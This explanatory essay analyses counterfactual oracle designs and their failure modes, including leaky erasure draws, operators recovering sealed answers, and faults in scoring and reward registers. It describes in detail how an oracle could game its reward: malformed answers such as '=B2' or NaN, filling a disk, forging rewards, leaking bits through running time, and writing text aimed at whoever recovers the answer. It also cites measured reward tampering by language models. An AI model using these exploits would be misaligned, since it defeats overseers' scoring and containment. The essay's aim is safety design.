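Suppose the storage program crashes on answers of unusual length, and the system treats a crash as an erasure. An oracle with positive scores can then give its honest forecast with thousands of extra decimal places and collect its score every time. If the system instead releases the answer after a crash, an oracle that receives penalties will avoid them by causing crashes. Neither default is safe under both kinds of score, so a better design gives every answer the same length and format and sets the lock before any program opens the answer.

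People can also be part of the causal path to erasure. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) describe an AI that starts only if a signal gets through a wire surrounded by unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. They warn that if the signal failed, people would probably doubt their estimate of the odds and try again. If operators reran the draw after an erasure, they would change ε, possibly by an amount that depended on how much they wanted the answer.

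### False thermodynamic miracles

Armstrong had used a noisy gas for a related purpose, in a construction he calls a false thermodynamic miracle. He wanted to make an AI act as if an event were almost certain when its designers know it is almost impossible. The designers cannot deceive the AI, because it is cleverer than they are and knows everything they know.

1. The designers send a signal down a wire through the gas. It almost always arrives intact. Very rarely, the random motion of the molecules wipes it out and replaces it with a random signal. This is the "thermodynamic miracle".
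2. They give the AI a utility that is the same constant in every world without a miracle. Its actions can make a difference to its utility only in worlds where the miracle happened.
3. The signal is a code of 100 binary digits that switches on a second AI, and the designers send the correct code. After a miracle, the 100 digits would be random and would match the code with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The first AI therefore plans as though the second will almost certainly stay off, while fully expecting it to switch on.
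4. The code arrives and the second AI switches on. In the only worlds that still matter to the first AI, the noise happened to replace the code with an identical copy. The AI changes its plans and carries on.

An oracle designed in this way would get utility only in worlds where noise destroyed its answer before it reached the readers. The design also addresses the problem of prediction, in which an oracle that learns there has been no erasure has no incentive left. The arrival of the right code never completely rules out a miracle, so some incentive remains. But that incentive is smaller by a factor of about 10³⁰, so any other difference in utility between the AI's options would outweigh it.

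Armstrong assumes that the AI cannot cause a miracle or make one more likely. He concedes that it is difficult in practice to define such an event and to make sure the AI cannot affect it, but he was mainly looking for flaws in the theory. The definition is hard partly because, if the noise replaces a signal with an identical one, nothing in the received signal reveals the replacement. An automatic scoring system would then have nothing to record, whereas an ordinary erasure leaves a record. The construction therefore suits an AI whose utility depends on the state of the world and not one that learns from recorded rewards.

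Armstrong also sketches a version without any gas, in which a predictor estimates the probability the AI assigns to each possible signal and sends the signal with the lowest probability. The AI can do no better than treat all signals as equally likely, and the predictor breaks the tie in a way known to the designers. Armstrong prefers the physical version because he thinks it is easier to define an event at a point in space and time than to be sure that an AI cannot get around a limit on its computation.

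### What training does when answers can shift the draw

An oracle usually reaches its behaviour through training, and a leaky draw distorts the training itself. In a policy gradient method, the learner tries out answers and makes each one more or less likely in proportion to the reward it earned. With a reward of I_E · S, the average adjustment follows the gradient of

Σ π(o) · P(E | o) · s(o),

where π(o) is the probability that the oracle gives the answer o. Take the earlier example of an honest answer that scores 0.8 and a worse one that scores 0.5 but doubles the chance of an erasure from 0.01 to 0.02, and suppose that the oracle gives each of them 5,000 times. The honest answer earns 0.8 in each of about 50 erased episodes, or 40 points in total. The worse answer earns 0.5 in each of 100, or 50 points, and training shifts towards it.

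Supervised learning doesn't reward an answer for causing erasures, because after an erasure it moves the oracle's answer towards the recorded outcome. But it still learns from a skewed sample. In the example above, the worse answer accounts for two thirds of the erased episodes although the oracle gave it only half the time. If answers also affect which outcomes the sample contains, the learner can settle on a wrong forecast. In the earlier example where F is equally likely to be 0 or 10, an answer of 10 leads to an erasure only when F is 10. A learner that starts at 5 trains on zeros and tens equally often and stays at 5. A learner that starts at 10 trains only on tens and stays at 10, so it ends up in the loophole even though the training doesn't select for it.

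Forum participants disagreed about whether giving a zero reward in read episodes really differs from skipping the update. The participant who worried about a long series of zeros had talked to Armstrong and had the impression that he considered a zero equivalent to skipping, or at worst slower. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, the network learned only from erased episodes, so in practice they skipped the update in read ones.

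The simplest policy gradient multiplies each adjustment by the reward, so a reward of zero has the same effect as skipping the update. Most practical versions first subtract a baseline b, usually a running average of the reward, so that an answer becomes more likely only if it did better than usual. If the average includes the zeros, every read episode makes the oracle's answer slightly less likely. These changes cancel out on average and add only noise, so the learner still favours answers that cause erasures.

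If the learner skips the read episodes and averages only the scores of the erased ones, the adjustment follows the gradient of a different quantity:

Σ π(o) · P(E | o) · s(o) / Σ π(o) · P(E | o).

This is the average score among erased episodes, and an answer cannot raise it merely by making erasures more common. In the same example, b is near 0.5 while the oracle mostly gives the worse answer, so the honest answer gains 0.3 whenever an erasure follows it. Once the oracle mostly answers honestly, b is near 0.8 and the worse answer loses 0.3. Each question needs its own baseline, because a single average would encourage erasures on easy questions and discourage them on hard ones.

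Skipping the unerased episodes can also make learning much faster. If ε is 0.01 for every answer and the two answers always score exactly 0.8 and 0.5, one erased episode of each shows which is better, and getting one takes 100 episodes per answer on average. A learner that averages in the zeros has to distinguish 0.008 from 0.005, which takes about 7,700 episodes of each by the usual statistical standard.

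The drawback of skipping is that an oracle whose answers prevent erasures receives no corrections. In the comments on Wei Dai's post, Ofer imagined an algorithm that scrambles a network after every failure and leaves it alone after every success. If run for long enough, it would produce a network that succeeds in every later episode, because it would eventually scramble any other. Ofer later withdrew the argument as it applied to common learning algorithms, and Christiano replied that most of these optimise only performance within the episode. Gradient descent would not steer an oracle towards answers that prevent erasures, but it also would not correct an oracle that came to give such answers for some other reason.

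## Operators who know that an answer exists

Even after a sound draw calls for an erasure, the answer stays in storage until the outcome arrives, because the automatic system can't compute the score without it. For a question about next month's stock price, the wait is a month, and throughout it the operators know that the forecast they wanted still exists.

Reading it during that month would do more harm than reading an ordinary answer, because the oracle's reward is still undecided and a reader can change the outcome it depends on. So until the system has recorded F, no information about o may reach any person, or any outside system that could act on it, such as a trading program.

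*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017), an early version of the proposal, describes the threat in cryptographic terms. Alice asks the questions, and an eavesdropper, Eve, sees every message Alice receives. The oracle knows a secret key and earns its maximum reward if Eve learns it. The key stands for an argument good enough to persuade Alice to release the oracle. In this model an erasure blocks the answer completely, but real equipment can let part of it through.

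### How an unread answer can leak

The most obvious leak is a copy of the answer. A nightly backup will make one, perhaps on a machine that nobody thought to seal. The program that receives the answer may write its opening characters to an error log. Even if every copy is safe, anyone who can see how much disk space is free can work out how long the answer is.

Running time also carries information. Suppose operators can see when the oracle starts and stops, to the nearest second, and the oracle may run for up to 17 minutes. It can then choose among about 1,000 durations, which is enough to convey about 10 bits. Running time can affect people even without a prearranged code. If traders have noticed that long runs tend to come before gloomy forecasts, a long run that ends in an erasure will make some of them sell.

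Armstrong's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, is a useful comparison for judging how bad such a leak is. It must choose its answer from a short list, so it cannot spell out the key, but people do read the answer it is scored on. A leak of 10 bits turns every erased episode into a run of a low-bandwidth oracle with about 1,000 options. Armstrong doesn't say how short the list must be to be safe. A very short message might be enough for the oracle to escape a badly built box, but one that had to persuade many sceptical outsiders might need to be huge.

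Operators can close these paths by making every episode look the same from outside. They give the oracle a fixed running time, pad every answer to the same file size, and log only that an episode took place. They also need to hide the results of automatic tests during erased episodes. Armstrong lets Alice run tests on an answer before she decides whether to receive it, and she would learn something about o if a result appeared on a screen.

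Operators who have read 50 forecasts about the same company can also guess fairly well what a hidden one says. Such a guess is not a leak, because it is based on earlier answers and would be the same whatever the oracle had written this time.

### Reacting to the erasure or to the answer

After an erasure, some of the operators' reactions would be the same for every possible o, and the rest depend on what o was. The example of the guess depends on this distinction.

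Suppose a company would make a profit of 10 with no forecast and nothing unusual going on. After an erasure its managers, annoyed at having no forecast, hire consultants, and the profit falls to 9. The oracle will honestly forecast 9, because E(F | E) is 9. This may be a slightly odd number to give managers who get a forecast and never hire the consultants. But the consultants cost the same whatever the oracle wrote, so it gains nothing by writing anything else. Armstrong stresses that, in general, Alice's behaviour after an erasure determines the oracle's answers in the episodes without one.

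Operators can plan their reaction to an erasure so that it supplies the oracle's score. In a 2019 forum post called *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle and gave an example in which people want to know which of a million AI safety projects to fund. They commit that, if they don't see the oracle's answer, they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare the results. Then they ask the oracle which team it expects to outperform the others most consistently, and use the comparison to score its answer. A contestant suggested a more open-ended version, in which the operators wait a week after an erasure and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves, which the oracle has to predict.

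The argument for honesty fails if reactions depend on o. If the managers recover the forecast and act on it, different forecasts lead to different profits, and the oracle again has an incentive to choose among them by their effects. The strength of that incentive depends on how likely the managers are to recover the forecast.

### What a recovered answer does to the forecast

In the model from the 26-company experiment, a company that would make F0 without a forecast makes 0.7F0 + 0.6o once people read a forecast o, so the forecast misses by 0.7F0 − 0.4o. Now suppose that somebody recovers an erased answer in time to act on it with probability ρ, whatever the answer is. An oracle with a quadratic penalty then minimises

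(1 − ρ)(F0 − o)² + ρ(0.7F0 − 0.4o)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best answer. For F0 = 10 it is

o = (10 − 7.2ρ) / (1 − 0.84ρ).

An oracle trained by supervised learning never chooses answers for their effects, but its forecast will drift too, because some of the recorded profits are now affected by a recovered forecast. The oracle's forecast settles at (10 − 3ρ) / (1 − 0.6ρ), where the average error is zero.

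| Chance of recovery, ρ | Answer that maximises reward | Answer that supervised learning settles on | Profit if people read the reward-maximising answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 10.13 | 10.32 | 13.08 |
| 0.5 | 11.03 | 12.14 | 13.62 |
| 0.9 | 14.43 | 15.87 | 15.66 |
| 1 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

Both columns are close to 10 when recovery is rare. At ρ = 0.1 the reward-maximising answer is wrong by about 1%, which hardly anyone would notice. The learner does somewhat worse than the maximiser because it treats the recorded profit as a fixed target, while the maximiser allows for its own effect on that profit.

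At ρ = 0.5 the best answer is 11.03, which is wrong either way, since the profit is 10 if nobody reads it and 13.62 if people do. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a forum post on how oracles might manipulate the world, warns that attempts to make events more predictable can be very dangerous even when they don't end in a self-fulfilling prediction. An oracle facing a leak gives an answer between the profits in the two cases, so a check for forecasts that come true on publication would miss its answer.

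The chance of an erasure, ε, does not appear in the calculation, because ρ is already the probability of recovery given an erasure and the oracle earns nothing in the other episodes. When the answer can influence the draw, a larger ε does shrink the oracle's gain.

ρ also has to be the oracle's own estimate. If the oracle thinks there is a one in ten chance that the operators will open the box, it will forecast 10.13, even if they would never do so.

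### When the answer jumps

The values in the table change gradually because profits in the company model respond linearly to forecasts. The penalty then has a single lowest point, which moves gradually as ρ grows. If some answer far from the honest one would become exactly true when people read it, the penalty has two separate low points, and the oracle can switch from one to the other.

Suppose a stock will be worth 50 on average if nobody reads a forecast, with a standard deviation of 20. A bidder trusts the oracle enough to buy the whole company at any price of 60 or more that the oracle names. Forecasts below 60 have no effect. The honest answer, 50, has an expected penalty of 20² = 400 whether or not anyone recovers it. An answer of 60 has an expected penalty of 400 + 10² = 500 if nobody recovers it and zero if somebody does, so its overall expected penalty is 500(1 − ρ).

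The two are equal at ρ = 0.2. If the chance of recovery is 19%, the oracle's best answer is exactly 50. At 21%, it is 60. Operators who tested the oracle with recovery chances of 5%, 10% and 15% would find it perfectly honest every time and have no warning of the change.

In general, if the self-fulfilling answer is a distance d from the honest one and the standard deviation is σ, the oracle switches when ρ exceeds d²/(σ² + d²). If the bidder needed a price of only 52, the threshold would be 4/404, or about 1%. More uncertainty also lowers the threshold. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that strictly proper scoring rules give higher scores on average when the outcome is less uncertain, and a recovered answer of 60 removes all the uncertainty.

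In this example, any predicted price of 60 or more would come true. Heitzig remarks that when several answers satisfy the condition for a correct public prediction, choosing among them is an act. The leaky oracle chooses 60 because that gives it the smallest loss in the cases where nobody reads the answer.

A long answer gives an oracle more room to influence a reader than a number does. One contest entry proposed asking a counterfactual oracle for the best posts that a research forum would publish in some future period, and scoring the prediction by its similarity to the real posts. The oracle could predict the posts honestly and add a paragraph addressed to whoever recovers the file. If the extra paragraph lowered the score by 0.001, and a reader who obeyed it could raise the score by 0.1, adding it would increase the oracle's expected score once the chance of recovery passed about 1%.

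### Destroying the answer

Deleting the answer as soon as the system has scored it only prevents people from reading it after the score is final, when reading o can no longer affect the score. The oracle has no more to gain from a reader at that point than from the reader of an ordinary answer. Deletion also stops operators from comparing old erased answers with their outcomes, which is the most direct way to check how good the oracle is.

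Timing matters when one erasure covers several questions. Armstrong allows this by adding the scores, so the reward is I_E(S(F1, o1) + … + S(Fm, om)). Suppose o1 is a forecast for June and o2 a forecast for July. If operators open the June forecast on 1 July, they may act on it in ways that affect July's figure, and the oracle could bias its June forecast to make July easier to predict. The operators therefore have to keep every answer sealed until the last outcome is known.

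Choosing questions whose answers the system can score at once would shorten the dangerous period. Another contestant imagined giving the oracle the records of 100 mice given various cancer treatments five years earlier, and asking for a program that estimates how long each mouse lived. An automatic checker would run the program on the records and score it within minutes. Unlike next month's prices, the mice's lifespans are already fixed, so a recovered answer can't influence them, although it might still be written to persuade its reader of something else.

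A participant in the *Contest* thread proposed a box that destroys itself if anyone tampers with it after an erasure, leaving the oracle with whatever reward the system had last set as the default. The proposal was meant to stop outside attackers, but tampering by curious operators would also set it off. If the box destroys itself before anyone can read the answer, ρ falls to nearly zero.

The default reward then needs to be chosen carefully. Suppose the penalty is quadratic and the default is zero, the best reward available. The oracle would then benefit when people attack the box, so it would have an incentive to use any leak that let it tempt them. Even with no leak, tampering can distort the forecast by removing some outcomes from the record. Suppose a stock falls to 20 in a crisis, which has a probability of 0.1, and otherwise stands at 50, so that its average is 47. Suppose also that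 operators break into the box in half of all crises, when they most want the forecast, and never at other times. The forecast is then scored only against the remaining outcomes, which average 48.4, so it is too high.

The thread discusses a sharper version of this problem at length. A contestant wanted the oracle to predict crimes, but conceded that it could not predict one that disabled the oracle or its scoring system. Another participant answered that the system should immediately give the oracle the reward it would earn if an attack happened. Later, if the system still worked, it would add the reward for no attack minus the reward already given. If an attack wrecks the system, the oracle keeps the correct score for an attack, and if no attack comes, the two rewards add up to the score for no attack.

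The objection was that a trained oracle doesn't pursue reward as such. Training changes it only when the system survives to apply the update, so it would never learn to forecast a successful attack. It could still learn to forecast failed attacks, and the contestant thought operators could treat such a forecast as a warning, as long as they remembered that the real attack might well succeed. For an ordinary price question, the oracle can't get the double reward, because a broken seal doesn't reveal the future price.

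### Hiding the erasure from the operators

Operators who don't know that an erasure has happened have no reason to go looking for the answer. A proposal by the forum user sandfort keeps them from knowing during the episode, for a particular kind of question. The oracle chooses a message from a fixed set and a time during the episode to send it, and the system delivers it then unless there is an erasure. The operators learn about the erasure only when the episode ends. They then enter the message they wish they had received and when they wish it had arrived. If the messages match, the oracle's penalty is the square of the difference between the two times.

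In one of Sandfort's examples, researchers need to know when to stop a research programme. The oracle sends a single alert at the point where further work would produce worthless or dangerous results. Delaying the alert lets the researchers keep what they have already learned, whereas a warning on the first day would change the whole programme.

The method works because operators normally hear nothing before an alert. Until the alert is due, an erased episode looks exactly like an unerased one, so events are the same in both. After that, continued silence gives operators more and more reason to suspect an erasure. If alerts are equally likely to come at any time and ε is 0.01, operators who have heard nothing by the halfway point should put the chance of an erasure at 2%. That chance rises to 9% nine tenths of the way through and to about 50% at 99% of the way. If ε is 0.1, it passes 50%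 by the nine-tenths mark. A larger ε helps in detecting a leaky draw, but it also makes an erasure harder to hide.

Two details could spoil the design. First, sandfort sets the reward at minus infinity if the messages don't match. With several possible messages, an oracle that was not completely certain of any of them would expect a reward of minus infinity whatever it sent, so it would have no reason to prefer one to another. The examples avoid this because they need only one message. Second, sandfort suggests letting operators end an episode early, and notes that nothing happens if they try this when there was no erasure. Trying would therefore reveal whether an erasure had occurred, though if it had, the episode would already be over.

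Hiding the erasure is much harder for a plain question such as next month's price, because people expect an answer within minutes and would infer the erasure when none arrived. The system could send a made-up forecast instead, but people would then act on it, and the outcome would no longer be one in which nobody had a forecast.

### Promises and insurance

The remaining option is for operators to know about the erasure and leave the answer alone. In Armstrong's early paper, Alice must not repeat her question until the matter is resolved and the oracle has its final reward. The contest's sample entry, a forecast of Google's stock price, assumes that after an erasure the programmers won't ask this or any other oracle again for a month. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which discusses how to question predictive models safely, similarly proposes having the model predict a world in which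 people had committed in advance not to look at its output if a true random number generator signaled them not to.

A promise affects the forecast only to the extent that the oracle predicts the operators will keep it. With ε at 0.01, operators may go through dozens of episodes before they have to keep their word, and they may mistake the first erasure for a malfunction. Promises to do something are even more likely to be broken. Funding two random teams for a year takes a lot of effort after an episode that produced no advice, and an oracle that expects the operators to give up will base its forecast on that. A contestant with a related worry about low-bandwidth oracles suggested running the experiments before switching the oracle on and hiding the results from it, so that the forecast doesn't depend on whether anyone would carry them out later.

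Armstrong mentions that Alice could supply part of F herself, for example by judging how well a project went. She would need great discipline to enter her judgement dispassionately during an erasure, without knowing the prediction. If she had secretly read it, her judgement would give o another way to affect its own score.

Money could make the promise easier to keep. This idea, called "erasure insurance", came up in the contest thread during an argument about the plan to predict messages from one's future self. The contestant who proposed that plan also saw that if operators whose answer had been erased consulted another oracle, which predicted a message from a further week ahead, messages could pass backwards along the chain from the distant future. A hostile AI that arose anywhere along the chain could then write the message that people eventually read, which would be dangerous even though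 the oracle had forecast it honestly.

The participants' solution was to stop using oracles for N days after any erasure involving an oracle that looks N days ahead, and to compensate clients through an insurance policy. The policy would be cheap because erasures are rare. If ε is 0.01, the fair premium for a $1 million payout is $10,000 per episode. Outside these pauses, people could use oracles as often as they liked. The pause breaks the chain, although a message could still come from a hostile AI that arose within the N days.

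Insurance can also discourage operators from recovering an erased answer, but only if recovery voids the payout. Otherwise, an operator could receive $1 million after an erasure, recover the answer, and keep both. If the insurer pays only when the seal is intact at the time of scoring, an operator who would gain $400,000 from the forecast gives up $1 million by opening the box, a net loss of $600,000. The payout also has to be a fixed sum, because an insurer that paid according to the value of the lost answer would have to read it first.

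Large insurance payouts change the world the oracle describes. One participant wanted to buy enough erasure insurance to influence even global physics experiments, so that people in the erased world could defend themselves against almost anything. The oracle would then forecast what happens when its operators suddenly become rich, but the people reading that forecast would have paid the premium and received no payout.

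## Measuring the outcome and recording the reward

If the operators keep an erased answer sealed, only the automatic scoring system processes it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument holds only if the oracle cannot manipulate this system. An answer can trigger a fault in the scoring program, even though a program cannot be persuaded.

### Five steps from the outcome to the reward

1. A source that the designers chose in advance, such as a price feed, reports F.
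2. The system stores the reported value as f.
3. The system checks its records to see whether an erasure took place.
4. If one did, it computes S(f, o).
5. It writes the result in a reward register, where the oracle or its learning algorithm picks it up.

After a true erasure, the designers want to reward the oracle with the true score, S(F, o). The oracle receives the recorded score, which is whatever number reaches the register. The two scores are equal only if every step of measuring and recording works. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) draws a similar distinction for tests of AI agents, where a score shows only that the grader awarded credit.

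The source can be wrong even when the oracle does nothing to cause the error. Suppose a stock will be worth 50 on average, and the price feed returns zero whenever it breaks down, which happens 2% of the time. The oracle's best answer is then 49, because its reward depends on the number the system stores. This forecast is slightly too low, but the oracle has no motive to influence anybody, since its answer doesn't affect the breakdowns.

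The answer can affect f if the two share equipment. Suppose one disk holds both the answers and the prices, and the system uses the last price it saved whenever it cannot save a new one. The oracle could answer with that last price, followed by enough zeros to fill the disk. The system could not then save a new price, so it would score the answer as perfect. Collecting the prices on a separate machine prevents this.

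Computing the score is little more than a subtraction, but the program has to interpret the answer first. If the scorer is a spreadsheet with the outcome in cell B2, the answer "=B2" always matches the outcome exactly. Most programming languages also have a special value, "not a number", that never counts as greater than anything. A scorer that deducts points when the error is greater than 1 would deduct nothing from an oracle that gave this answer. Designers can prevent both tricks by accepting only answers that consist of a fixed number of digits.

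Open-ended questions need a more complicated score, which an oracle might exploit without breaking any rules. If the system scores a predicted forum post by the words it shares with the real one, a list of the forum's most common words might score higher than an honest attempt. *BenchShield* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor tests of AI agents, similarly concedes that an agent can respect every boundary the designers declared and still exploit a weak criterion for success.

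The last step only copies a number, but a fault there could give the oracle more reward than any other fault. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the register accepts any number, a forged reward of 1,000 equals the total from 1,250 genuine scores of 0.8. The register should reject any number outside the range of possible scores.

### Erasures that exist only in the record

The system pays a score whenever its records show an erasure, so a false record can lead it to score an answer that people have read. Let η be the chance of a false record in an episode without an erasure. Among all the episodes that the system scores, the share in which people read the answer is

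(1 − ε)η / (ε + (1 − ε)η).

If η is 0.001, this share is 0.9% when ε is 0.1, 9% when ε is 0.01, and 50% when ε is 0.001.

The share has the same effect on the oracle's reward as ρ, the chance that somebody recovers an erased answer. With ε and η both at 0.001, an oracle forecasting the company that would make 10 without a forecast would therefore answer 11.03, even if nobody had tampered with anything and every true erasure was perfectly sealed. The bidder who buys at any price of 60 or more is a worse case, because the oracle switches its answer from 50 to 60 once the share passes 20%, and a false record in about one read episode in 4,000 is enough to reach that share.

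Missing a true erasure does less harm. The oracle receives zero reward for an answer that nobody read, and the operators waste an episode. This is a problem only if some answers make a missed erasure more likely than others do, which has the same effect as a leaky draw.

Operators can keep two independent records of the draw and score an answer only when both show an erasure. If each is wrong once in 1,000 episodes, both are wrong once in a million, and at ε = 0.001 the share of scored answers that people had read falls from 50% to 0.1%. Operators can also connect the lock to the reward register, so that the lock opens only after the register has recorded the zero reward and closed for the episode. A false record of an erasure would then leave the operators without a forecast, but the oracle could never earn a score for an answer that people had read.

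### Why rare erasures make forgery attractive

An oracle that could forge its reward would need neither a false record of an erasure nor a good forecast. If the erasure probability ε is 0.001, an honest answer that scores 0.8 earns 0.0008 on average. A worthless forecast with a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the system record a full reward of 1, whether or not an erasure takes place, earns 0.001 on average, so the oracle does better by giving it. Designers could easily overlook such a fault. Even if they knew which answer to try, they would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

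The rarity of erasures matters here because the forgery can work in every episode, while honest answers earn reward only in erased ones. If the forgery can work only after an erasure, the erasure probability ε scales the value of both answers equally, so it doesn't affect which is worth more.

| Erasure probability, ε | Expected reward of the honest answer | Chance of success a forgery needs if it can work in any episode | Chance it needs if it can work only after an erasure |
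|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 8% | 80% |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.8% | 80% |
| 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.08% | 80% |

An oracle may be able to attempt a forgery without giving up its forecast. If it can attach the attack to a nearly honest answer that scores 0.79, it loses only 0.01 of its score after an erasure. At ε = 0.001, the attack is then worth attempting if its chance of success is above 1 in 100,000 when it can work in any episode, or above about 5% when it can work only after an erasure.

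These figures are a strong reason to keep the scoring program off and the register disconnected in episodes without an erasure. The system should also load the program only after the answer is in storage, so that loading it gives the oracle no clue about the draw.

Under the quadratic penalty −(F − o)², the oracle already receives the maximum reward, zero, in every episode where its answer is read. Forging a zero can raise its reward only after an erasure, so a small erasure probability ε does not increase the incentive to forge, as long as the register cannot record positive numbers.

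### Tampering in Armstrong's simplified model

Armstrong later built a simplified model in which an oracle has a tampering option. The oracle predicts a number between −5 and 5, and its penalty is the squared difference between the prediction and the next observation, which depends on the prediction that people see. Without tampering, the lowest average penalty is 0.25, for a prediction of −2.5. Predictions in a tiny region around 2.5 represent hacking the set-up or tricking a person, and their penalty is zero.

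One version of the oracle tried all 101 values in steps of 0.1, found 2.5, and predicted only that afterward. A version limited to the 11 whole numbers could not predict 2.5. In 1,000 runs, it settled on −2 about half the time and on −3 the rest, with an average penalty of 1.

The counterfactual version had a one-in-ten chance of an erasure on every turn, which replaced its published prediction with zero. It learned only from the erased turns and soon settled on predicting 1, the average observation after a published zero. In Armstrong's model, this oracle has no incentive to predict 2.5, because the tampering works only if 2.5 is published.

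That result depends on where the model puts the weak point. The scoring system receives the stored prediction even after an erasure. If 2.5 exploited a fault in that system, its penalty would be zero, while the honest prediction of 1 would have an average penalty of 1 because the observations vary. An oracle that searched for the lowest penalty would choose 2.5. Armstrong's counterfactual learner would probably still settle on 1, because it averages past observations instead of searching for a low penalty.

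### Turner's objection and Dai's reply

In his 2019 post on counterfactual oracles, Wei Dai argued that neither tampering nor self-fulfilling predictions could occur if only an automated system saw the answer during training, and if that system was secure because it only computed the distance between the answer and a label (the recorded outcome).

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, called this a large assumption. A physical system computes the score, and the oracle's predictions can affect that system. Turner argued that trying to make the scorer very hard to hack has the same problem as boxing, which means confining an AI so that it cannot act on the world. The operators are "still running a system that is looking for ways to hurt you".

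Dai asked whether the risk was really comparable. In his version, the system stores the answer in a memory buffer with hardly any processing, someone or something else produces the label independently, and a simple distance measure compares the two. He thought this was much safer than reinforcement learning or than producing the labels after seeing the answer.

Dai's position is strong for numerical questions. A price below $1,000 in dollars and cents has 100,000 possible values, so designers could test the scorer on all 10 billion pairs of answer and outcome before using it. An ordinary computer can check that many pairs in minutes. Designers could not test every possible answer if answers were pages of text.

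Such a test also covers only the scoring program, while Turner's objection concerns the whole machine. On some memory chips, a program that rapidly rereads the same cells can flip bits in neighbouring cells. If an oracle shared a chip with the scorer, its computation might change its score regardless of the answer it gave. A separate scoring machine that receives only the digits would remove this route, but designers have to anticipate each route.

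One participant in the earlier forum discussion of the design made this complaint more generally, saying that such proposals rely on winning "a game of engineering cleverness" against a superintelligence and that designers would probably miss some corner case. Another replied that this seems to describe AI safety as a whole.

Christiano replied to Turner that gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a neural network, would not optimise for hacking the scorer. An answer that changed f to match itself would produce an update of zero, so training would neither correct nor reinforce it. By contrast, if a policy gradient learner came across a forged reward of 1 when honest answers averaged 0.8, it would make the forgery more likely each time.

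Christiano conceded that an oracle which gave itself a perfect score would stop receiving updates. He added that the same is true of a network that interferes with its training in any other way, or copies itself to another machine. He therefore thought the question belonged to inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained network to pursue its training objective.

### What training cannot tell apart

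Dai then restated the problem in terms of loss, a score with the sign reversed so that lower is better. Designers want training to produce an oracle that minimises the true loss, the actual distance between its answer and the label. Training might instead produce an oracle that minimises the computed loss, the number the physical scoring system puts out, and only this kind of oracle would hack the scorer if it had the chance.

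In every episode without tampering, the two give the same answers, receive the same scores and undergo the same updates, so even a million such episodes would give the operators no evidence about which one they had. Dai suggested that telling them apart might require looking at how the networks work internally.

He soon noticed that minimising the true loss was not enough either, because an oracle could reduce that loss by moving the label closer to its answer. An oracle that had forecast a price of 50 might, if it could get out of its box, trade shares until the price was 50. Its forecast would then be accurate, and no record would be false.

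| What the oracle minimises | What it would do if it could rewrite the record | What it would do if it could move the price |
|---|---|---|
| Computed loss | Record a price of 50 | Move the price to 50 |
| True loss | Leave the record alone | Move the price to 50 |
| True loss, treating the price as beyond its influence | Leave the record alone | Leave the price alone |

Dai concluded that designers need the oracle in the last row, which minimises the true loss while pretending that it has no influence on the label, even if it does. He called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and wondered whether training could be made to converge on one. He also added a note to his post saying that he had changed his mind.

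The update rule in supervised learning already treats the label as fixed, which is some reason to hope for this kind of oracle. But the rule describes how the designers adjust the network, and the network's reasoning may not treat the label as fixed. If the network has learned that companies react to forecasts, it has information about its own influence that it must not use.

### When a hostile party controls the record

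Even an oracle that treats the outcome as beyond its influence can end up serving someone other than its operators. Dai's post describes what he calls "reward takeover", in which the oracle predicts that a hostile party, such as an unaligned AI or an unfriendly government, will take control of its training data or reward signal. Simulators who controlled the record could pose the same danger.

The hostile party needs to control f only in erased episodes. The oracle foresees the value that the party will choose for f, so its best answer is that value. With ε at 0.001, control over one episode in 1,000 would shape the answers that people read and act on in the other 999.

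All four assumptions about the erasure can hold while this happens, because the hostile party writes the same f whatever the oracle answered. The oracle has no motive to manipulate anyone and forecasts the record as well as it can. Dai listed reward takeover among several remaining problems, and so he thought Armstrong and O'Rourke were wrong or misleading to call their designs both safe and useful.

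The size of the effect depends on the question. Suppose a stock will be worth 50 on average, and there is a 1% chance that a hostile party controls the record and writes 1,000. Under a quadratic score, the oracle's best answer is 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 59.5. If the system rejects any price above 100, the hostile party can write at most 100, and the best answer falls to 50.5.

A limit of this kind does not help when the answer is a message. Suppose the oracle earns a reward only if it predicts, word for word, what the operators will write after an erasure, and they are equally likely to write any of a million messages. If there is a 0.1% chance that a hostile party controls the record and always writes the same message, that message is about 1,000 times as likely as any other. The oracle will give that message as its answer, so the operators will almost always read a message from a hostile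 party, even though that party probably doesn't exist.

Questions that resolve soon reduce the danger. If the question is about tomorrow's closing price, a hostile AI that does not exist today has little time to take over the record. Operators can also use the median of three sources. If each source independently has a 1% chance of falling under hostile control, the chance that at least two do is about 0.03%. But an AI that could take over one source could probably take over all three, so the chances would not be independent.

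### Measurements of tampering in language models

Nobody has measured whether a capable counterfactual oracle tampers with its scorer, but researchers have measured how often language models tamper with theirs. Most of these tests involve agents that can run programs and edit files, which an oracle cannot do, so the rates do not apply directly to one. The tests are better evidence about which training methods produce models that tamper and which defences work.

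Anthropic reported in 2024 that models trained on easy forms of cheating, such as flattering the user, sometimes went on to modify their own reward function without any training to do so. Adding harmlessness training did not prevent this.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The models worked in a closed environment that also offered shortcuts, and a grader outside it recomputed the results. Thaman recorded an exploit whenever a model skipped required steps, copied answers from the grader's files, or tampered with the code that measured its work. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. OpenAI's o3 had a rate of 11.8%, and tampering was its most common exploit.

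DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 share the same architecture and initial training. After that, V3 learned mostly from examples and R1-Zero mainly by reinforcement learning. V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero. All of their later training differed, so the comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. The result does fit the difference between the update rules, because only reinforcement learning makes a successful forgery more likely.

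Across all models, exploits rose sharply at the fifth step of a series of tasks, the first step that a model could not check for itself. An oracle forecasting next month's price also cannot check its answer when it gives it.

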